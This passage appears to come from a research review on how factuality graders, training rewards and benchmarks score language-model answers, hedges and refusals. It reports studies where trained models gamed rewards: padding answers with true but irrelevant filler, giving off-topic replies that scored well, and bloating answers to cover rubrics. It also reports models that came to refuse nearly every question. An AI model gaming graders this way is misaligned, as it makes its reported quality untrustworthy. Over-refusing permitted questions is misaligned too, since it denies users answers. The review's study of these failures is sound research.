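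The phrases barely affected the sixth grader, GPT-4o-mini with instructions to rate consistency, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. It rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases when the source was accurate, and in 3.1% when the source contradicted well-known facts. A grader like this may give credit for a well-known fact that the source never mentions.

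### Weighting claims by importance

Surprising claims aren't always useful. For example, Biden's middle name is hard to guess, but it doesn't help someone who asked which party he belongs to. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* proposes VITAL, a set of scores based on how much each claim matters to the question. GPT-4o labels every claim "vital", "okay" or "less important", regardless of whether it is true, and the grader calculates precision only on the vital claims. To measure recall, GPT-4o also lists the vital facts in a set of source documents and checks how many the answer contains.

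To test these scores, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then make two altered copies of each answer, one without the most important fact and one with that fact falsified. For example, when asked which tribe Geronimo led, GPT-4o answered Apache, then changed it to Sioux in one copy and left the sentence naming the tribe out of the other. The table gives the results for questions with a single answer.

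| Measure | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision on vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Recall of vital facts | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Answers missing a vital fact | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

A wrong answer barely lowers FActScore because the key fact is only one of many claims. The original answers contained about 22 claims on average, about four of them vital. One new error in a vital claim therefore lowers ordinary precision by about 4.5 points and precision on vital claims by about 23 points, close to the drops in the table.

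Only the recall measures detect when an answer omits the key fact. Neither kind of precision does, and removing that fact even makes an answer slightly less likely to contain an unsupported vital claim, because it has fewer vital claims to get wrong.

VITAL helped less with open-ended requests such as "Tell me about George Washington". Falsifying a key fact lowered precision on vital claims from 82.7% to 75.4%, only slightly more than it lowered FActScore, which fell from 83.6% to 78.8%. GPT-4o had labelled 11 of the 29 claims in a typical answer as vital, and it isn't obvious whether someone's birthplace matters more than their occupation. The test may also overstate VITAL's benefit, because GPT-4o both chose which fact to falsify and later judged which facts were important. Users might have chosen differently.

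### Generic replies in dialogue

A reply such as "I don't know about that" contains nothing to check, and such replies were already a problem for graders before LLM judges became common. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) introduced BEGIN, a collection of about 12,000 replies from dialogue systems that had to base their answers on a given passage. Human annotators classed 23.5% of the replies as fully supported by the passage, 70.1% as containing something unsupported, and 6.4% as "generic", a category that includes greetings, admissions of ignorance and remarks too bland to tell anyone anything new. The annotators agreed with each other fairly well, with an alpha of 0.7.

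Dziri and colleagues argue that a generic reply is usually better than an unsupported one because it doesn't mislead anyone. But programs that compare a reply's words or meaning with the passage gave generic replies a lower median score than unsupported ones. Q², a program that turns a reply into questions and looks for the answers in the passage, scored the two groups about the same.

Much of the problem is that these programs give higher scores to replies that share words with the source passage. One system received a passage that named Ringo Starr and George Carlin as narrators of *Thomas the Tank Engine*, and replied that Starr had created Pokémon and Carlin had directed it. That reply is false but repeats names from the passage, while "I don't know about that" repeats almost nothing.

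### Hedged answers

Most hedged answers, unlike generic ones, still make a claim that a grader can check. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests whether hedging affects the verdict. Its benchmark, EMBER, adds phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing their content. In one test, the judge gets a reference answer and marks a single reply right or wrong. In the other, it has no reference and must choose between a right reply and a wrong one. The table shows how often five judges recognised the right reply. The first two columns of figures cover single replies written by GPT-4, and the last two cover pairs in which the wrong reply is always unhedged.

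| Judge | Single, plain | Single, hedged | Pair, plain | Pair, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Hedging lowered the figure in nine of the ten comparisons. But it hardly affected human judges who marked single replies. They were right 87.3% of the time about plain replies and 87.0% about hedged ones.

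The exception is GPT-4-turbo, which accepted slightly more correct replies when they were hedged. It also accepted more wrong ones, 11.5% compared with 8.3% without hedging. These differences are small, and it accepted slightly fewer correct replies from another chatbot when they were hedged, so this is weak evidence that any judge favours hedging.

The design of the test may explain why GPT-4o lost 19 points on single replies but only 5 on pairs. Some of the hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", sound like the start of a refusal, and a judge that sees only one reply can reject it for that. A judge that compares two replies can still choose the correct one. GPT-4-turbo showed the reverse pattern, perhaps because a slight bias against hedging matters more when two replies compete. Neither explanation is certain, because the two tests also use different kinds of questions.

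The measured penalty for hedging also depends on how the competing answer is worded. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) pairs assertive wrong answers with tentative right ones, but EMBER suggests that plain wrong answers are a harder test. All five of its judges chose the hedged right answer more often when the wrong one included a phrase such as "very confidently" than when it was plain (90.3% versus 88.3% for GPT-4o). The judges also mildly penalized expressions of confidence, so a test that changes both answers can understate the penalty for hedging.

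The judge's instructions also affect how much an assertive tone changes the result. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one of two candidates sound more assertive changed the probability of the outcome by at most 0.02 under one judging prompt, 0.04 to 0.11 under the baseline prompt, and 0.08 to 0.14 under a third. The paper attributes the largest shifts to scoring criteria such as fluency and authority, which an assertive tone can satisfy without better content.

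A grader might reasonably score a hedged right answer below a direct one, since the direct one is more useful. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) propose ranking answers from best to worst in this order: right and direct, right but hedged, wrong but hedged, wrong and direct. They tested five reward models, which are programs that score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the right answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the direct one higher than the hedged one, the opposite of the proposed ranking.

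Fein and colleagues partly corrected this without retraining. They compared a reward model's internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed that component before the model calculated its score. The corrected models scored direct wording higher on questions where they had ranked the plain answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where they had ranked them wrongly.

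The penalty for hedging can be large enough to reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model's answers beat a weaker one's 58.6% of the time. After researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers, those answers won only 22.8% of the time.

### Confident vagueness

Judges seem to be more lenient toward vagueness than toward doubt. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. In one example, an answer about how exercise reduces visceral fat and lowers the risk of diabetes becomes a statement that exercise "helps with weight" and "supports health". They compared four reward models and three LLM judges with people on 100 pairs of answers, mostly to questions about language research. Both kinds of grader chose the vague version more often than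 people did, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. An earlier paper, *Towards LLM-based Autograding for Short Textual Answers* (2023), found that ChatGPT was more generous than human graders to vaguely related content in students' answers.

These results are compatible with the ones on hedging because the two studies edit answers differently. EMBER's hedges add doubt but keep the specific answer, whereas the rewrites by Bharadwaj and colleagues remove the specifics without adding doubt. The rewrites also touch on more topics, which can make an answer look more complete. Both results would make sense if graders respond to how confident and thorough an answer sounds. If so, a writer who is unsure of a figure may score better by writing confident generalities than by giving the figure and admitting doubt, although neither study compares the two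 directly.

Real sentences can be both tentative and vague. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a study of AI graders for job interviews, Llama-3.1-8B gave a score of 1 to a candidate who said of feedback, "I try to take it constructively and see it as a chance to grow." The paper suggests that "I try to" made the candidate sound unsure, but the model's stated reason was a lack of detail. A human interviewer might well have agreed with that reason.

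### Hedges in ordinary answers

When researchers add hedges to a fixed answer, they choose where the hedges go, but in ordinary model output a hedge may indicate that an answer is less likely to be right. Suppose 90% of a model's plain answers are right but only 50% of its hedged ones. A judge without a reference answer could then be more accurate overall if it marked hedged answers down, though this would be unfair to the hedged answers that are right. A judge with the reference answer has no such reason to mark them down, because it can check each answer directly. The experiments therefore show that hedging can change a verdict when the content stays the same, but they don't measure how much accuracy judges lose on answers that models hedged without researchers' edits. Natural hedging may also change the content, since a model that has low confidence in a date may give only the decade.

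Studying natural hedges requires deciding which answers are hedged, and LLM judges often change their decisions about this when challenged. For *Jagged Judges* (2026), Meta researchers had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, judge several kinds of text and then challenged their verdicts over ten turns. One task was to decide whether answers to political prompts were hedged. On average, the models changed 12% of their yes-or-no verdicts when the challenger expressed mild doubt, 54% when the challenger claimed that independent reviewers disagreed, and 64% when another language model argued against them. GPT-5.2 kept 88.5% of its verdicts across all kinds of pressure, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet kept only 12.5%.

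These figures measure how stable the verdicts are, not whether judges favour hedged text. They also overstate the problem for most graders, which give one verdict and are never challenged on it. When the researchers only repeated a question, added irrelevant characters or reordered the arguments, each model changed only 2% to 9% of its verdicts on average across all the tasks, even though the researchers had chosen borderline cases. The hedging task has no agreed right answers, so we can't tell whether the changes improved the verdicts. On tasks with agreed right answers, most changes made the verdicts worse, including 70% of those that followed arguments from another model.

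## What models learn when a factuality grader sets the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and a training program adjusts the model to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Over thousands of repetitions, the model moves towards whatever scores well, including habits the reward's designers never wanted. Jiang and colleagues had to teach their models to write padded biographies, but training on a grader's score can produce such tricks without anyone teaching them.

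### Meta's three-part reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta used VeriScore to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, on about 4,000 synthetic questions (*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, 2025). The original VeriScore program takes about two minutes to grade an answer, which is too slow for training, so they ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

If an answer has F supported claims out of T extracted, its reward is

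F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second rewards detail. The third rewards relevance and general quality, with W equal to 1 if a language model picks the answer over one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on the second and third terms. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

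An early experiment showed why relevance needed its own term in the reward. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that Wildes is an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law. That reply would score well on precision and detail, although the user learns only one thing about Wildes.

The researchers then trained versions with different weights and tested them on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The table gives the averages. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

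| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

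Rewarding only precision raised precision by 24.7 points, but GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often than not. Adding relevance to the reward reduced that gain by only 1.6 points and raised the win rate against the original model to 54.4%. The model rewarded for precision and detail but not relevance had the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate, because it had learned to add general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

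With λ at 0.1, the model made 88% more supported claims than the original, but its win rate fell to 45.7% even with the relevance term in place. Going from 20 to 40 supported claims raises the logarithm by about 0.67, which adds 0.067 to the reward at this weight. That is two-thirds of the 0.1 the model gets for winning the comparison. With λ at 0.01, the same increase in claims adds only 0.007.

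The paper's main results, 23.1 points more precision and 23% more supported claims, come from a version with λ set to 0, which doesn't use the detail term. That version's average win rate of 54.4% depends heavily on two of the six tests, where it won 65.2% and 59.8% of comparisons. On the other four it won between 47.1% and 52.8%, so GPT-4o picked each side about equally often.

The researchers did not have people check the answers because they considered the estimated $4 per answer too expensive. They used different language models for grading in training and in testing, but both graders followed VeriScore's method. A model that had learned to exploit a weakness in that method could therefore score well with both.

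### Whether rewarding precision shortens answers

When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained a model with a precision-only reward, the total number of claims fell by 12%, from 45.6 to 40.1, but supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The paper measures detail by the number of supported claims, so the answers became more detailed by that measure. Its table therefore doesn't support its statement that a model trained only for factuality learns to give "much shorter and less detailed responses".

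The 1 in the denominator may be part of the reason. Under ordinary precision, F / T, one correct claim scores the same as fifty, whereas under F / (T + 1), one scores 0.5 and fifty score 0.98. Adding a claim that has probability p of being supported changes the expected score from F / (T + 1) to (F + p) / (T + 2), which is higher if p is greater than the current score. After one correct claim, the model therefore gains by adding another that is more than 50% likely to be supported, but after ten, the next must be more than about 91% likely.

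Answers did get less detailed before reinforcement learning. The researchers had the model write ten answers to each of about 3,000 other questions and trained it to imitate the answer with the highest ordinary precision, which cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. Reinforcement learning then raised the number above 23.5. The warning about short answers therefore seems right for ordinary precision, but not for the formula the researchers used later.

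### All-or-nothing checking

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward called Binary RAR. A checker compares the whole answer with retrieved documents and gives it 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. An answer with one error among fifty claims gets the same 0 as a complete fabrication. A claim that the documents neither support nor contradict does not lower the reward.

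"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also earns 1. Answering can therefore never be worth more than abstaining, however sure the model is, and the confidence threshold is effectively 100%. The same goes for a remark that is true of almost anyone. What keeps the model talking is a second part of the training objective, the KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If the penalty has weight β, the best possible trained model would give each answer a probability proportional to

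original probability × e^(reward / β)

All error-free answers get the same boost, so the model should keep its original preferences among them, including any preference for detailed answers over vague ones. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, and the results depend on the size of the penalty, β. In one test, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers when β was 0.001, and raising it to 0.003 prevented this. But the researchers used 0.001 for the larger of their two main models and 0.003 for the smaller, so the safe value probably differs between models.

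The larger model, Qwen3-8B, became much more selective after training. The number of claims in its biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it began to abstain 55.2% of the time, and wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. When the researchers made it guess, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so training hadn't erased the answers.

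Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained the model with a VeriScore reward. The error rate in long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6% with VeriScore and to 37.5% with Binary RAR. The two versions differed more on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges general helpfulness. The original model scored 54.7, the Binary RAR version 53.9 and the VeriScore version 42.2. The researchers attribute the VeriScore version's lower score to partial credit, which they think lets a model earn points for true but superficial statements. However, they describe no relevance term in their VeriScore reward, and Meta's ablation suggests that leaving one out lowers the win rate by about 11 points. So the comparison between VeriScore and Binary RAR can't show how much of the drop came from partial credit.

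### Paying for refusals

A reward can also give "I don't know" its own score. For short questions, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for a reply in the wrong format. A model with probability p of being right gets an average reward of p for answering and 0.1 for refusing, so answering scores better only when p is above 10%. The reward therefore favors guessing even when p is 11% and about eight in nine answers would be wrong.

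Even this low threshold had a large effect on hard questions. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0% of questions after training, while its right answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from about 4% to about 12%. On the easier TriviaQA, wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%, though some of that rise may come from training on other TriviaQA questions.

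The model refused unanswerable questions only when the prompt told it to. Wang and colleagues told one version to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer, but in only half of its training prompts. When they removed that instruction from the test, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. They recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before the user's question.

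A higher reward for refusing can lead a model to refuse nearly every question. KnowRL, another training method, gives 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being correct, answering earns 3p − 1 on average, which is more than the reward for refusing only if p is greater than two-thirds. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, an October 2026 study that tried to reproduce five training methods, reran KnowRL with several settings. After four of the runs, the model refused about 97% to 100% of questions. After a fifth, which followed the published recipe, it refused about 0.2%.

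The study also tested KnowRL's released model on 500 SimpleQA questions. It refused 93% of them and answered two correctly, while the model it was trained from answered nine correctly. Measured accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, matching the published improvement, because the measure leaves out refusals.

For long answers, Wang and colleagues use an all-or-nothing reward like Binary RAR, with small deductions for formatting errors and for giving little information. Their results show a much larger loss of correct information. On LongFact, a set of questions that need multi-paragraph answers, Qwen3-4B's answers went from 22.6 claims, 89.9% of them correct, to 14.7 claims, 97.3% of them correct. The average answer lost about six true claims and two false ones. Two likely reasons are that Wang and colleagues removed the KL penalty and that the model was already accurate on this test, so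 there were few errors to remove. On biographies, where it made far more mistakes, the model began refusing about 30% of requests.

They tried two ways of restoring the lost detail. Rewarding the number of claims, relative to the original model's answer, made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the versions they compared. Using a language model to judge which answer was more informative hardly increased the number of claims, perhaps because the judge marked down the original model's longer answers for their errors. A reward equal to the share of supported claims did slightly better on claim accuracy than all-or-nothing scoring, which makes it less likely that Binary RAR's success comes mainly from giving no partial credit.

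### Rewarding what a model already knows

Most of these rewards don't distinguish between facts a model omits because it hasn't learned them and facts it omits because leaving them out is safer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, address this by first finding out which facts the model has learned. The original model answers each question eight times, and they extract the claims from its answers and check them against Wikipedia. They then remove duplicates and unimportant claims and use the remaining supported claims as a checklist for that question.

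One part of the reward is the share of the checklist that a new answer states correctly, and another is the share correct among the items it addresses. If the checklist has 20 facts and an answer gets 12 right, contradicts 3 and omits 5, the first part is 12/20, or 0.6, and the second is 12/15, or 0.8. A third part, which covers claims beyond the checklist, is the average probability that the answer's claims are true, as estimated by a small model trained on the claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted. None of this requires a search during training.

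The table shows Li and colleagues' results from training Qwen2.5-14B with different parts of the reward. LongWiki and LongFact are sets of questions that need long answers, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by 32.

| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% | |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
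| Estimated truth only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| Both | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

Rewarding only estimated truth made the model's answers accurate but sparse, while rewarding only the checklist barely improved accuracy. Combining the two rewards avoided the loss of recall, but precision was somewhat lower than with the truth-only reward. A reward based on FActScore alone produced results between those of the truth-only and checklist-only rewards, with a FActScore of 54.8% and a LongWiki recall of 53.2%.

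The high win rates are less impressive because the original model here was a pretrained one that had not been trained to follow instructions. When training started from the instruction-trained version, precision on LongFact rose only from 78.8% to 80.8%, although recall rose from 41.2% to 68.6%. In that case, the training mostly got the model to state more of what it knew. Because the checklist is built from the model's own eight attempts, it can't teach the model anything that none of them included.

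Calibration-aware generation, the method in *Only Say What You Know*, trains a model to leave out doubtful claims without using a reward. VeriScore grades each sentence of the model's reasoning, and a program labels the sentence reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to rely only on the reliable sentences. The model learns by imitation to produce both the labels and the more cautious answer. Smaller models also learn from a larger one trained the same way.

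The first stage raised Qwen3-8B's average precision on five benchmarks from 60.2% to 70.8% and lowered recall from 79.4% to 73.1%. Across three Qwen models, the method made final answers 56% to 63% shorter. The drop in recall may understate how many true claims were lost, because recall doesn't count true claims beyond the first K.

### When the reward is coverage

Developers also train models with rubrics, which are lists of points that a good answer to a particular question should contain. The usual reward is the share of points covered, weighted by importance. This is like measuring recall without precision, so models can learn to make too many claims rather than too few.

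In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with this reward. Coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the answers became almost four times as long and filled up with needless or false statements. A judge that didn't see the rubric preferred them to the original model's answers only 3.1% of the time. In RubricHub, the source of the rubrics, about 90% of the points require something to be present and fewer than 9% require something to be absent, so adding text seldom lowers the reward.

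Their correction, FORK, adds a precision score. A program splits the answer into units of about a sentence, and each rubric point is worth one credit, split among the sentences that address it. If four sentences tell a patient to see a doctor about chest pain, each gets a quarter of a credit, while a sentence that alone covers two points gets two credits. A language model sets the minimum credit a sentence needs to count as necessary, and separately judges whether the sentence is correct. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, as in F1@K, with an optional weight that favours one of them.

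The table compares FORK with other rewards on the medical questions. Length is relative to the original model's answers.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | | 1.0 |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Coverage, plus two general points | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
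| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

The paper's abstract understates the improvement. It gives the win rate before the correction as 10.6%, but that is the rate for a method that adds new rubric points during training. The win rate with the standard coverage reward was only 3.1%.

Adding two criteria to every rubric, one for necessary content and one for correct content, hardly helped. Using a language model's choice of the better of two answers as the reward produced a win rate almost as high as FORK's, so FORK's main advantage over that simpler reward is keeping more of the required content. The problem was also milder on science questions, where the coverage reward won 38.6% of comparisons and FORK won 61.5%. Ryu and colleagues don't describe the grader searching for evidence when it judges correctness, so FORK may still reward a false sentence that the grader wrongly judges to be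 correct.

### Which gains survive a common test

Each of these papers used its own models, questions and graders, so their results are hard to compare. The October 2026 reproduction applied five methods to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them on two sets of short questions and two sets of long ones. The methods were Meta's reward with λ set to 0, KnowRL, FLAME, FactAlign and FAITH.

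Almost none of the published gains held up. No method did significantly better than the untrained model on the short questions. On the long ones, FAITH had the highest precision for biographies, but its biographies averaged three words. Meta's method had the best F1@K on both sets, but its precision on biographies was 34.2%, slightly below the untrained model's 35.1%. With irrelevant claims removed from the count, its F1@K was 0.342, compared with 0.325 for the untrained model. That difference was statistically significant when K was 20 but not when K was 23.

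This is a weak test of Meta's method, as *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* acknowledges. The rerun used 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number, and adjusted a small added component instead of the whole model. In the first of its two runs, the average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718, so the model had learned little from the reward. The trained model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, also fell from 41.6% to 23.1%. The reward probably didn't cause this, because accuracy was already down to 23.6% after the preceding imitation stage.

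Other comparisons conflict. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a VeriScore reward, the share of false claims in its biographies fell from 76.2% to 51.7%. This result, from a different team and model, supports Meta's finding that such a reward can greatly improve measured precision. But when *Only Say What You Know* reran a VeriScore reward on Qwen3-8B, precision on biographies fell slightly, from 30.7% to 29.7%. Its rerun of Binary RAR gave 29.6%. On Llama-3.1-8B, both rewards raised average recall by about 13 points and left precision almost unchanged. The rerun suggests that the size of the gain depends heavily on the set-up. It doesn't refute the earlier results, because the paper was promoting a rival method and used different training questions and GPT-5 as the grader.

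The common test also shows that off-topic facts can earn a high score. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, Meta's reproduced model said it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. The reply earned 0.93 for precision and nothing for relevance. Relevance adds at most 0.1, so an on-topic answer with 0.80 for precision would have scored only 0.90, even if it won the comparison.

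The reward formula encourages "filler" (true but irrelevant statements), as the reproduction concludes, but the short training run didn't clearly increase it. Filtering out irrelevant claims removed 1.4 supported claims per biography from the untrained model's answers and 1.1 from the trained model's. On general factual requests, it removed 4.0 and 4.4, respectively. These counts are probably too high, since people who checked a sample agreed with only 55% of the filter's "irrelevant" labels.

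The choice of evidence mattered more than the choice of training method. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers. Meta's method scored slightly below the untrained model with web search results and significantly above it with Wikipedia, although the biographies were the same.

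## How factuality benchmarks score refusals and hedges

Developers choose their own training rewards, but they and their customers compare finished models on public benchmarks. Every benchmark needs a rule for scoring replies such as "I don't know", and these rules differ enough to change which model scores highest.

### True answers that say nothing

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?" An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "I have no comment" and "You smash a mirror" therefore both get full marks for truth, and a model that gave the first reply to every question would get a perfect truthfulness score.

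TruthfulQA scores informativeness separately from truth to catch replies that avoid falsehoods by saying little. The researchers gave each answer a label from a list, each with a fixed score from 0 to 1, and an answer passes if it scores at least 0.5. "I have no comment" earns 1.0 for truth but normally only 0.1 for informativeness. It earns 1.0 on both if nobody can answer the question yet, such as who won the 2032 presidential election. "Voodoo dolls have many uses" gets 0.2 for informativeness because it is vague. Hedging does little to raise a false answer's truth score. A model that says it isn't sure but thinks people use about 10% of their brains gets 0.2 for truth.

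The table gives the share of answers that passed. GPT-3 is the largest version of OpenAI's 2020 model, and UnifiedQA is a family of question-answering models.

| Answers from | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, standard prompt | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, prompt asking for care | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| UnifiedQA, smallest version | 58.0% | 49.2% | 8.0% |
| A person with internet access | 94% | | 87% |

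Asking GPT-3 to be careful nearly tripled its share of true answers, but most of the gain came from uninformative replies. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only about three points. The change still helps a user who would have believed the falsehoods, since false answers fell from about 80% to 42%.

The paper is best known for finding that larger models were less truthful, but the second score also changes this comparison. The smallest GPT-3 model gave true answers to 37.0% of the questions and the largest to 20.4%, but the largest gave more answers that were both true and informative (18.2% against 14.2%), because many of the smallest model's true answers were uninformative.

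### SimpleQA's three labels

A single label can cover both truth and informativeness if each question has one short answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with SimpleQA, the OpenAI benchmark on which o4-mini and GPT-5-mini guessed at such different rates.

One SimpleQA question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply is correct if it fully contains that answer and doesn't contradict it. It is incorrect if any part contradicts the reference, even with a hedge, so "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is incorrect. A reply is "not attempted" if it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it. By that definition, "a striker" would be not attempted, although it is true of Weghorst.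 SimpleQA therefore gives no credit for vague but true answers, even though they earn full factual precision.

Wei and colleagues combine the results in an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and a abstentions, *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) writes the same score as

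F = 2c / (2c + 2i + a)

A wrong answer lowers the F-score more than an abstention does, because it adds 2 to the denominator instead of 1, but the difference is small enough to encourage guessing. Wei and colleagues warn that a model scoring below 50% should always guess if it is at least 50% sure. The formula implies an even lower threshold. Answering a question the model had left blank, with probability p of being right, raises the numerator by 2p on average and the denominator by 1, so the score improves if p is greater than F/2. At an F-score of 40%, any chance of being right above 20% is enough.

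They suggest closing this loophole with a fixed penalty for wrong answers, though somebody then has to choose its size.

### Four measures on the FACTS Leaderboard

Google's FACTS Leaderboard (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) combines four benchmarks. FACTS Parametric has 2,104 questions that models must answer from memory. It uses SimpleQA's labels and adds "unknown", for cases where the grader can't tell whether a reply matches the reference answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each reply three times, and the leaderboard averages the results.

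The extra label separates the grader's uncertainty from the model's. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), by contrast, counts a reply as "not attempted" whenever the grader fails to return a valid grade, so a grading failure looks like a refusal.

Cheng and colleagues report four figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly, and attempted accuracy is the share of attempted questions it answers correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of these two, as in SimpleQA. The "hedging rate" is the share of replies graded "not attempted", so it mostly measures refusals. A tentative answer that names the right person should still be graded correct.

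Guessing is the best strategy for accuracy, the share of all questions a model gets right, while attempted accuracy, the share of attempted questions it gets right, encourages hedging. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 45 right, and would get 4 of the other 40 right by guessing. Guessing on those 40 raises its accuracy from 45% to 49% but lowers its attempted accuracy from 75% to 49%. A model could even score 100% on attempted accuracy by answering one question it was certain of and refusing the rest.

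The paper compares OpenAI's o3 with GPT-5 as an example. o3 has higher accuracy, 57.0% against 55.7%, but it declined only 1.9% of the questions, while GPT-5 declined 13.3%. GPT-5 has higher attempted accuracy, meaning accuracy on the questions a model attempted, at 64.3% against 58.2%. The 1.3-point gap in accuracy could easily be chance, since each figure has a margin of error of about two points, but the 6.1-point gap in attempted accuracy is much larger. The leaderboard nevertheless ranks models by average accuracy over the four benchmarks, so guessing gives a model an advantage in the headline score.

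### Subtracting points for wrong answers

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that popular tests such as the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU still give no credit for abstaining. Some newer benchmarks, however, penalize errors.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software. Its index adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention or a partial answer. The resulting scale runs from −100 to 100. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but it doesn't give the penalty. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus came first on the index with 36% accuracy and a score of 4.8. Only three models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by refusing every question.

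Jackson and colleagues consider this a limitation and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty. Answering would then raise a model's expected score whenever its confidence exceeded 33%, rather than 50%. But a one-point penalty should rank a model that never answers above one that is wrong more often than right. A smaller penalty has to be justified by how much errors harm users, which can't be inferred from the rank of a hypothetical model.

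Their separate "hallucination rate" is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model answered correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, more than it answered correctly.

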